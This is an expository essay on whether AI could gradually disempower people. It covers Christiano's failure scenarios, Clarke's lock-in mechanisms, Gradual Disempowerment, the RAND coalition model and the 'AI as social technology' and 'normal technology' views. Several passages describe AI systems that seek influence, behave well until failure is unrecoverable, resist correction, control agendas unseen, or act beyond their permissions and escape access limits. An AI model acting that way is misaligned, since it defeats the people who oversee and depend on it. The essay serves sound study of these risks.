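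Christiano calls the gradual loss of control to machines "going out with a whimper". He thinks people would grow richer for a while, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The other half of Christiano's post describes a more violent failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only until people can no longer recover from many of them failing at once. The slow decline can happen without such systems. Christiano describes both as what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its users want. In the comments, he says his median expectation is that they will manage it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

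He presents no data and no formal model. People have often observed that measurable goals are easier to pursue than others, and machine learning widens that gap if his description of it is right. He assumes that people eventually lose the ability to repair their proxies, which most of his critics dispute.

### Vinegar, traffic lights and other objections

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers this argument with a historical precedent. According to the post, George Dantzig used the simplex algorithm to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer's plan contained. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and adopted a common-sense diet. The post presents this as a case in which a powerful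 new optimiser arrived and people used it to great effect where it worked and ignored it elsewhere.

Dantzig could reject the vinegar plan before anyone followed it, because he knew what an ordinary meal was. Christiano's account allows for a long period in which people catch bad plans in this way. He worries about plans whose faults are much harder to see, such as a policing policy whose worst effects appear in the records as improvements.

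Donald Hobson, commenting under Christiano's post, thought that people would catch most of these tricks too. A system that learns by trial and error has to try tricks in public before it learns which ones go unnoticed. If software for reducing crime made the report form longer, people would soon see why reports had fallen. They would correct the software many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and each scandal would make other buyers more cautious. Hobson had in mind systems that minimise traffic jams by sending drivers round in circles, and he expected the results to be no worse than modern capitalism. His argument is weaker for software that can predict people's reactions, because such software can discard the obvious tricks before trying them.

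Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make an old problem worse. He argued that organisations already pursue what they can measure, and that a system with general intelligence ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and repeating what works, or of choosing whatever a model predicts will work. He agreed that AI need not work this way, and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

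That concession matters more now than it did in 2019. People routinely give language models instructions that contain no number, such as a request to explain both sides of a planning dispute, and often get good answers. But developers train these models partly on people's ratings, and a rating records whether an answer seemed helpful to the rater. So even when users ask for something in the right-hand column of Christiano's table, training may still reward what is in the left.

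Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, suggested another reason for cautious optimism. People's values might combine easily measured goals with a complicated understanding of the world, in which case good enough proxies could capture them. He said he did not know whether this was true, and six years later he was the first author of the most detailed case for pessimism.

### How a bad arrangement could become permanent

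Even if proxies fail, people might simply replace them. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, noticed that Christiano had not fully explained why they couldn't, and suggested five mechanisms:

1. **Competition.** Each company or police department does better in the short run by using the system, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.
2. **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the system lobby to keep it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to introduce new rules in 2019.
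3. **Ambiguity.** Defenders can point to rising numbers, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.
4. **Dependency.** Society can't function without the systems, and the schools that trained people to do the work have closed.
5. **Opposition.** The systems resist correction, because correcting them would lower their scores.

The first three mechanisms explain delay. Clarke uses dependency and opposition to explain permanence, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the argument rests mostly on these two. To illustrate dependency, Clarke compares AI with electricity. If a study found that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid and probably attack the study, but they would be very unlikely to switch the power off.

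Clarke's historical cases fit the argument to different degrees. Shah particularly liked the comparison with the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes that bought guns from the British had an advantage over tribes that did not, so each had a reason to trade, and at first trade made them better off. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for what Clarke puts at about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. But the settlers were a separate people with their own aims from the start. Using them as a model for AI assumes that AI systems will also have their own aims, which the slow version of Christiano's argument was supposed to avoid assuming.

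Farming is a closer match. It may have made the average person's life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, although scholars dispute some of the evidence. Yet without anyone having to want it, farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations they could not have gone back to foraging, because they had too many people to feed and had lost the skills.

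Clarke also describes a case that directly tests one of Christiano's pairs. US police departments use a management system called CompStat to track crime and hold commanders responsible for it. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Clarke, whose source is a podcast, finds it plausible that the pressure on officers left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. But even by the officers' estimate, crime had fallen substantially, and people eventually discovered the under-reporting.

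They might not discover it if the records came from a machine that nobody could interpret. Shah disagreed, pointing out that researchers can inspect a machine learning system far more easily than a human brain. A commenter, Ofer, answered that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but have much more trouble finding out why Facebook showed them a particular post. Clarke accepted Shah's point for machines that replace people one at a time, but was less sure that it held for a system that replaces a whole institution, or for institutions that their owners redesign around machines.

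A permanent arrangement might still be a good one. The outcomes Clarke considers range from slow human extinction to a world much better than the present, in which people corrected the proxies along the way and captured much of what they value. He leaves open which of these would happen. He also suspects that people might lose control even if researchers solved intent alignment, but leaves that possibility for another time.

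### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work and the thinking. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

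If AI can do the work and the thinking, the economy, culture and the state would no longer depend on people. People would also be less able to steer these systems deliberately, since a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers. The systems would then drift away from what people want. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Kulveit and colleagues call this slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. In the worst case, people would be unable to secure even food and shelter.

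Dependence on people is neither enough to make an institution serve them nor always necessary. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. They add that governments which needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. But slaveholders in the American South depended on the people they enslaved and gave them no rights, while modern states support pensioners whose labour they don't need. The paper also makes a more cautious claim, consistent with these cases, that reliance on people has limited how badly a system can treat them before it collapses.

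### The economy and culture without people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer buying a cup of coffee. She gets it because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned some herself. If AI does all of this work, the baristas and most of their customers stop earning wages, and the economy responds less to what any of them want.

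Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over those too. Companies that keep close human control of their decisions would lose business to those that don't. Employers also pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for software. Expectations could speed up the change. If students think software will soon read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the software more.

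Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time as automation proceeds, then collapse shortly before it is complete. A decade of rising pay would therefore be compatible with the theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units, while the part that people direct grows from 90 to 200. People have more than twice as much to spend, but their share of control has fallen from 90% to 20%. Some people would happily accept this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, companies run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. The danger of relative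 disempowerment is that it may leave people with no means of preventing absolute disempowerment.

The argument about culture draws on theories of cultural evolution. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read material, so an idea might eventually spread among them regardless of its effect on people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. People could then get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting.

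Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. The episode shows a pattern passing from one model to another, but people did most of the spreading, because they found it funny or alarming. No one has yet observed a culture that machines sustain by themselves, so culture is the most speculative part of the argument.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government spends £100 billion a year. People pay £80 billion of it in taxes on wages and spending, and companies pay £20 billion in taxes on profits. Companies then replace most of their workers with AI. People now pay £10 billion, and taxes on AI profits bring in £90 billion. The budget still balances, and with a larger economy it might grow.

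| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from people | £80bn | £10bn |
| Taxes from company profits | £20bn | £90bn |
| Loss if people withhold a quarter of their taxes | £20bn | £2.5bn |
| Loss if companies move a quarter of their profits abroad | £5bn | £22.5bn |

Before the change, a tax revolt would hurt the government four times as much as a threat by companies to leave. Afterwards, the threat would hurt it nine times as much as the revolt. The treasury also has less financial reason to spend on people. Before the change, a school programme that cost £5 billion and eventually brought in £8 billion of extra tax paid for itself. If employers no longer want what the pupils have learned, and the programme brings in only £0.5 billion, the treasury loses £4.5 billion.

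Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government shared out the profits from AI as a basic income, as many people would want, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would live on government payments instead of funding the government through taxes, so the government would have leverage over them and they would have less over it.

Citizens still have the vote, and they have always had revolt as a last resort. Governments have needed soldiers and police officers, who come from the population and can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this check as well. A government might also use AI to draft and interpret its laws until citizens could not understand them without a machine's help, which would add to the loss of understanding that Danaher feared.

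Kulveit and colleagues support the argument about taxes by pointing to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the state's source of income. But Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still pay income tax and the state still needs them as workers, officials and soldiers. A voter's power also does not depend on how much tax she pays. Few politicians ignore pensioners, although pensioners receive a great deal from the state. The sums in the table show how bargaining power would shift, but the argument also depends on governments responding more to that power than to votes, law or habit.

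### How the failures feed each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although a healthy state might restrain a harmful economy, and a healthy culture might restrain the state, influence can also run the other way through the same channels. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for campaigns against regulation, and looser regulation would make it richer still.

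Attempts to fix the problem can do harm too. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what people hear. If reformers give citizens more direct control of the state, they also give more control to whatever shapes citizens' opinions. In addition, the incentives act on all three systems at once, and no one has to intend the overall result. Companies want cheaper labour, governments want an advantage over their rivals, and lonely people want companions who never lose patience.

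This reasoning shows that the failures could reinforce each other, but not that reinforcement would be stronger than correction. Tobacco illustrates both, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned cigarette advertising, and smoking declined. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong either force is. They infer the direction of change from present conditions, such as the labour share and the behaviour of rentier states, and assume that AI will become a better substitute for people in almost every role.

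Some critics dispute the argument's assumptions. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the model that Kulveit and colleagues built but disputes its starting conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in their paper and in a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because if progress stalled while companies still needed people for a tenth of the work, those people might be in great demand and, going by the wage model, their pay could still be rising.

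### Whether loyal machines would help people resist

One objection is that AI systems loyal to their users could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made a similar argument in his 2019 exchange with Christiano. He thought a world in which people had only partial control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo harms such as manipulation by social media. People who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose almost all control of the future. Shah likewise expected people to use capable AI to improve their own reasoning, so that it would not fall behind in the way Christiano describes.

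The commenter SoerenMind replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so people would need to be able to check their solutions. Christiano thought that even in many cases where people fail, they would be able to build AI that helps defend them from other AI, perhaps for a long time, though he expected this defence to break down eventually.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every system might do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. For example, suppose two haulage companies each earn £10 million if both keep human managers in charge. If only one hands over to machine agents, it earns £14 million and its rival £4 million. If both hand over, they compete away the savings and earn £8 million each. A perfectly loyal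 adviser at either company would recommend handing over, because the company would earn more whether its rival kept its human managers (£14 million rather than £10 million) or handed over too (£8 million rather than £4 million). The adviser could correctly warn that both companies will end up worse off, but that warning alone gives neither company a reason to hold back.

The companies need an agreement that both will keep, and loyal advisers might be very good at drafting one and checking that nobody cheats. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this. Their proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully while staying competitive, and tools that help groups bargain and cooperate. They also want better measures of human influence, limits on what AI may decide or own, and taxes on AI revenue. They expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs,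 the more companies will try to get round it, and countries that adopt one may fall behind those that do not. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

A company's loyal AI would serve the company, and the company's former employees would have their own, probably cheaper, assistants. With good advice, the employees would know exactly how weak their position was but would still have nothing to bargain with. The loyal-machine objection is therefore most persuasive if the warnings come early, while people still have wages to withhold and votes that governments fear. Shulman expected people with such systems to act at once. But the history of climate policy, which Clarke cites, suggests that people can hear a clear warning from reliable sources and still take decades to respond.

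### Policy myopia

A narrower version of the theory concerns what governments pay attention to. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper set around 2049, Sahoo (2026) imagines institutions after artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can). Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises before less visible structural risks.

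Sahoo describes a chain of three mechanisms. Information systems built to hold attention make dramatic problems seem more urgent than serious ones, so a ministry might neglect a slowly failing pension system to deal with this week's scandal. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention, until nobody is left who can plan far ahead. Officials then rely more on AI, which keeps applying values people gave it decades earlier. By then, the institutions can no longer argue for new ones.

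In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as ways to contest a decision and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures follow from the model's equations and are not forecasts. The irreversibility is largely an assumption, because the model includes a threshold below which rebuilding human expertise costs more than institutions will pay.

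Sahoo proposes deliberately inefficient remedies, including protected budgets for prevention. Another is to require people to deliberate over major decisions even where a machine would be faster, because the ability to deliberate fades with disuse. Governments already do something similar when they insulate central banks from day-to-day politics, so institutions may be better able to counter myopia than the simulation implies.

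### The RAND model and its warning signs

If people can lose influence gradually, they need a way to measure it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if all its members agree. By the usual definition, a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They identify three ways AI can reduce human agency, and a five-person committee that decides by majority can illustrate each. At the start, any three members form a minimal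 decisive coalition, so there are ten, all made up of humans.

The first way is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee automates some of its work and drops two members, any two of the remaining three can decide, so the minimal coalitions shrink from three people to two.

Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group. If they replace members one at a time, the minimal coalitions change as follows:

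| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing the first person with an AI member removes six of the ten all-human three-member coalitions, although people still hold four of the five seats. The third replacement also changes only one seat, but after it people cannot decide anything without an AI member's support, and the AI members can decide without any person.

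AI agenda control leaves every human vote in place. Suppose software cuts 40 possible hospital sites to three before the committee chooses one. All five members still vote, so the count of coalitions at the final meeting stays the same. An analyst would see the change only by treating the choice of the shortlist as a decision too. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted, Benjamin Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

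Moon and Boudreaux's main formal result is that the erosion of agency has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This state is a natural marker of irreversibility because the coalition could also decide whether to give back any of its power. The condition describes how power is arranged but not who holds it. A human dictator would satisfy it, and so, under the usual definition, would a committee that decided everything unanimously, since its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. An analyst therefore also has to look at the coalition's size and membership.

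The existence of this end state is a mathematical result, but it doesn't show whether a real society is moving towards it. Earlier theories motivated the model and supplied the idea that people may pass a point beyond which they lack the skills, institutions and standing to reclaim decisions. Applying the model also requires an analyst to identify the members of a coalition, which is easy for a committee but much harder for a market, or for an office where a manager signs whatever the software drafts.

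Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to follow the make-up of these coalitions over time, and to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. In the interview, Boudreaux suggests three simpler trends to watch:

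- how often people override an AI system's recommendations
- how much time and space they have to decide
- how wide the system's authority is, and whether it handles one task or many

A falling override rate can mean that the system has improved or that officials are checking it less. Suppose an official rejects 20 of every 100 recommendations in one year, and only 2 of every 100 three years later. She may be checking as carefully as ever if the system's mistakes have also fallen from 20 to 2, but if it still makes 20, she has largely stopped checking. Her office would need an independent count of the system's mistakes to tell which had happened.

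## The view that AI is one more bureaucracy or market

Some social scientists and computer scientists argue that AI is another of the impersonal systems that have run large societies for some two centuries by sorting people into categories and reducing them to figures. They expect people to struggle over AI as they have struggled over markets and bureaucracies. They disagree with people who fear a gradual loss of control, who tend to treat AI systems as new participants in society that might one day outvote the human members of a committee.

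*Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an early comparison of AI with bureaucracies and markets. People at first described all three as reliable, value-free ways of making decisions. When markets and bureaucracies failed, people noticed the values built into them and tried to regulate them, and CSET expects the same to happen with machines. One difference is that companies and ministries already held power when AI arrived, and they will shape what becomes of it.

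### Why language models might not be agents

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop the position most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026). They use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, such as a market, a bureaucracy or a democracy. They write mainly about large language models and call it a category error to think of these as self-motivated agents in the making.

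They first made this argument with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes intelligent agents as perceiving and acting on a changing world, building models of it, revising them as evidence comes in, and designing new goals. A language model is a statistical summary of text written by people who can do these things. Someone who asks one about a boundary dispute is drawing on what many solicitors, judges and neighbours have written, although she seems to be talking to a machine. Treating the model as an agent is a mistake similar to talking about what "the market" wants.

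### Simon and the need to simplify

Farrell and Shalizi take their account of institutions from Herbert Simon, one of the young economists whom Koopmans drew into linear programming. Simon thought that people can seldom optimise, because the world is complicated and they can process only a little information about it. Instead they satisfice, or settle for a solution that is good enough. A clinic manager who wanted at least 100 points could book 20 long visits and stop there, without finding the plan that scores 110.

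Institutions make up for some of this weakness. A baker needs to know the price of flour but not the state of every wheat field. Simon described companies and government departments, like markets, as "vast distributed computers" because they divide a problem among many people who each see a small part of it. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes this passage to show that Simon regarded AI as one variety of what he called complex information processing, a much older activity.

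Farrell and Shalizi add the idea of a coarse-graining, a representation that keeps some features of a thing and discards the rest. Prices, census categories and language models are all coarse-grainings. They recommend asking what information a coarse-graining loses and who gains from the loss. Their example is the grading of wheat in nineteenth-century Chicago, which let buyers trade grain without inspecting it.

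Suppose the top grade allows 2% dirt and sells for $1 a bushel, while the next grade sells for 90 cents. One farmer delivers 100 bushels with 1% dirt and another delivers 100 with 3%. The warehouse pays them $190 in total, mixes the two loads, and sells 200 bushels of top-grade wheat for $200. It keeps the $10 because wheat with 1% dirt gets the same price as wheat with 2%. Farmers suspected that someone was robbing them, but struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

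On this point Farrell and Shalizi concede almost everything to the critics of metrics, and they cite Scott on what officials fail to see. But they argue that a large society needs such simplifications, since gossip is enough to keep track of people in a village but not in a country of millions.

### Why they expect no post-human bureaucracy

Some enthusiasts hope that AI will replace officials altogether. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier suggested in 2025 that one vast AI system with a single interface might carry out all of a bureaucracy's tasks. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, complained that a chief executive's orders lose some fidelity at every level of management, and predicted that millions of agents would soon follow managers' orders without question.

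Farrell and Shalizi think this misunderstands what officials do. The Work Projects Administration, which employed people on public works during the Depression, had to help the unemployed immediately and also stimulate the economy. The War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. In both cases, Simon and two co-authors found that the conflict between goals extended to the lower levels of the organisation, and that officials revised their goals as well as their methods as they worked. The political scientist Charles Lindblom similarly argued that most coordination happens when people adjust to each other, and that central direction is only a small, visible part of it.

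This is a problem for O'Reilly and Hanson, who want representatives to set the goals and leave the rest to algorithms or markets. If officials keep discovering what a goal means while carrying it out, a legislature cannot fully set the goals in advance. A language model can propose a compromise between two goals, but Farrell and Shalizi say there is no general way to measure whether the compromise is good, and therefore no score that training could reliably improve.

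Subordinates also have their own interests. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the statistics. In Mao's time, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain that people needed, and more than 30 million starved. If a minister today asked a language model to assess the provinces, the officials would have a reason to tamper with the documents the model reads, and many could order their staff to write new ones.

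Unusual cases are a further difficulty. Suppose an office receives 900 routine claims and 100 unusual ones. One program decides 891 of the routine claims correctly but only 30 of the unusual ones, or 921 in total. Another gets 846 and 70 right, or 916 in total. If developers select for average accuracy, they will choose the first program, which gets 70 of the 100 unusual claims wrong. Farrell and Shalizi think every statistical model involves some version of this trade-off, and that a model may fail on a case without any sign that it has. An official who meets a strange case can use it to refine her understanding of the policy. She may also get it wrong, and Farrell and Shalizi don't compare error rates.

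The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) see more scope for central control. Hayek held that planners could never collect the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that if AI can put that knowledge into a form others can use, and process far more of it, an organisation has less reason to leave decisions to local staff. Farrell and Shalizi agree that a language model could combine paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics gathered in Florida. This might help the state serve citizens, or it might remove the privacy that the state's disorganisation had given them. But they expect the combined picture to be another coarse-graining, imperfect in its own way, and think that in the worst cases one small error could set off a series of others.

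Their own "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect, because nobody can tell exactly what the models filter out. This would be a problem for parliaments as well as dictators.

In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), Farrell says the dispute is partly about whom officials should answer to. DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal bureaucracy, was based on the idea that officials should answer to the people at the top. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. Farrell suspects that the two programmes differ much as Soviet planning and Stafford Beer's cybernetics did.

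### Two ways to classify the same borrower

AI can change how people argue with officials even if those officials keep their jobs. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares the categories that bureaucracies write down with those that machine learning finds in data. Its main example is credit in the United States.

Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged people by sex, race or marital status, or refused to lend in poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to scores calculated for each individual. Later, some began to use machine learning on much weaker signals, such as the average charge in a person's phone battery. The same woman might meet all three:

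| | Redlining | Credit score | Learned classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the lender refuses her | Her address | Her financial record | A pattern across many weak signals |
| Who is in the same position | Her neighbours | Strangers with similar scores | Strangers with a similar pattern, which may have no name |
| How she can object | Publicly, alongside her neighbours | Mostly alone, by disputing her record | With help from specialists, who may not understand the pattern either |

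Redlining was the crudest of these classifications and openly racist, but anyone could see it on a map. People who know their category can reject it, campaign against it or change their behaviour, and officials may then revise it. With a learned classification, software reclassifies people without their knowledge, based on behaviour such as clicks and payments, and does not respond to their objections.

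Visible categories did not by themselves give people much power. Farrell and Fourcade accept that democratic governments often ignored complaints, especially from marginalised groups, and that redlining lasted for decades. A good borrower excluded by a redlining map might also be approved under a learned classification. But they argue that people find it hard to organise around a category nobody has told them about, and that racial disparities can survive in the new scores while becoming harder to see.

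The difference matters most when the state classifies people. Bell argues that, under American administrative law, agencies should judge people individually and by announced criteria. An agency could announce that it uses a model, but a claimant would not learn from this which of her characteristics counted against her.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect continuity with the past, but their reasons have more to do with how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation), and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers (diffusion). Invention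 can be very fast while diffusion is slow, because firms have to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies in many respects on mid-twentieth-century technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard control as a matter of designing institutions and software well. At a clinic, for example, the manager could let a machine agent move next week's appointments but give it no access to medical records. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. A circuit breaker could stop the agent if it moved more than 30 appointments in an hour, and an auditor could check a sample of its changes. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they think she would end up approving them without checking, or the clinic would lose out to a rival with a less safe system.

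In a later guide to the essay, quoted in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, they say they never meant that there was "nothing to see here". They expect powerful technologies to have social effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone. They still reject the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design.

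The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controls will be enough if the AI's own aims are wrong. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be right.

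Slow diffusion is a good argument against the idea that machines will seize power suddenly, but a weaker one against the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could also take decades. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. He might call the AI a tool under human control, since the executives could stop using it. Kulveit and colleagues would question whether a company that stopped using it could survive.

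### Agents, and staff who can refuse

The claim about a category error is most convincing for a language model that answers a question and stops. A machine agent runs such a model repeatedly, giving it tools and the results of its earlier actions. It acts on the world, detects what has changed and revises its plan. This covers much of what Farrell and colleagues say agents do, although people usually supply the main goal. In 2026 agents carry out long tasks, and some, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, have taken unauthorised actions in real systems.

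Farrell and Shalizi answer the general worry by arguing that language models are not optimisers, even though developers use optimisation to train them. They cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, which found that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. An incoherent agent is probably less likely to follow a secret plan for years, but it can still carry out a short attack, such as breaking into a company's computers.

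Their own analogy also makes AI's lack of intentions less comforting. In a 2010 essay that Farrell quotes, Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have no purposes but do have "an implacable drive" to expand. If a system with no aims can have such a drive, people could lose control of AI whether or not it counts as an agent.

A more serious gap in the analogy is that people have always done the work of bureaucracies, and they could refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If Ball's millions of agents did that work instead, there might be nobody to refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency.

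Human staff are an unreliable safeguard, since they may obey a bad order, as one of Nixon's officials did, or resist a good one to protect their own interests. Such self-interested resistance is a principal-agent problem, which *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) counts among the risks of every advance in organisational technique. But even rare refusals can matter when an order needs many people. If 100 officials each have a 2% chance of refusing, and decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is only about 13%. If one of 100 copies of the same model complies, the rest probably will too. Real officials also influence each other, so this calculation overstates their advantage.

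Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model that refused an unlawful order could refuse it in every office at once. But whoever controls the model could retrain or replace it more quickly, and with less publicity, than they could dismiss thousands of civil servants. Farrell observes that a technology that helps an American president get round officials who resist him would help the Chinese Communist Party in the same way.

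*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes keeping people accountable for decisions and ensuring that staff who work with AI can check that it works correctly. The aim is to avoid "ethics sinks", in which responsibility for a decision disappears. Someone would then still be able to refuse, provided they had the time and standing to do so.

### What evidence would count

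Economic statistics are inconclusive so far. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay for radiologists were still rising. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but rising pay also fits the wage model that Kulveit and colleagues use.

Evidence about particular offices would be more useful. Farrell and Shalizi's view would be supported if agencies that dismissed their staff had to rehire them to handle exceptions and conflicts between goals, or if citizens got learned classifications changed as they once got redlining banned. It would be weakened if an office ran on agents for several years, handled unusual cases as well as its officials had, and had nobody left who could take the work back.

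The agent incidents bear more directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about control. If investigators find that an agent escaped because someone gave it too much access, better institutional design might have been enough to prevent the escape. If agents keep getting past access limits and circuit breakers that competent engineers set up properly, the case for control without a technical breakthrough becomes much weaker. An agency could also test the point about refusal by including unlawful orders in its drills and comparing how its machine agents and officials respond.

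## When does maximising a measure harm the goal?

People have to tell machine agents what to pursue, and often give them a number to maximise. Goodhart's law is a reason to worry about this, but it describes a tendency and doesn't distinguish harmless targets from ruinous ones. Two computer scientists and a philosopher have tried to state exactly when maximising a measure harms the goal. Health targets in England in the 2000s give some idea of how well their results apply to people, and tests of AI agents in 2026 do the same for machines.

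### A model of true and proxy utility

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who gives a robot a goal but can't list everything she cares about. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, applies a version of their model to anyone who pursues a simplified measure, such as a university department that counts its publications. The model has four ingredients:

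- True utility is a score for how good the state of the world is. It depends on every feature that matters, such as people's happiness and the beauty of their surroundings.
- Proxy utility is a score that depends on only some of those features. The others are unmentioned.
- Cost rises with every feature, and there is a limit on it. Beyond some point, more of one feature therefore means less of another.
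- Each feature has a lower bound, which is the lowest value it can take.

A feasible state must respect two kinds of constraint, the cost limit and the lower bounds. Nobody has to be able to write down true utility, and a proxy would be of little use to anyone who could.

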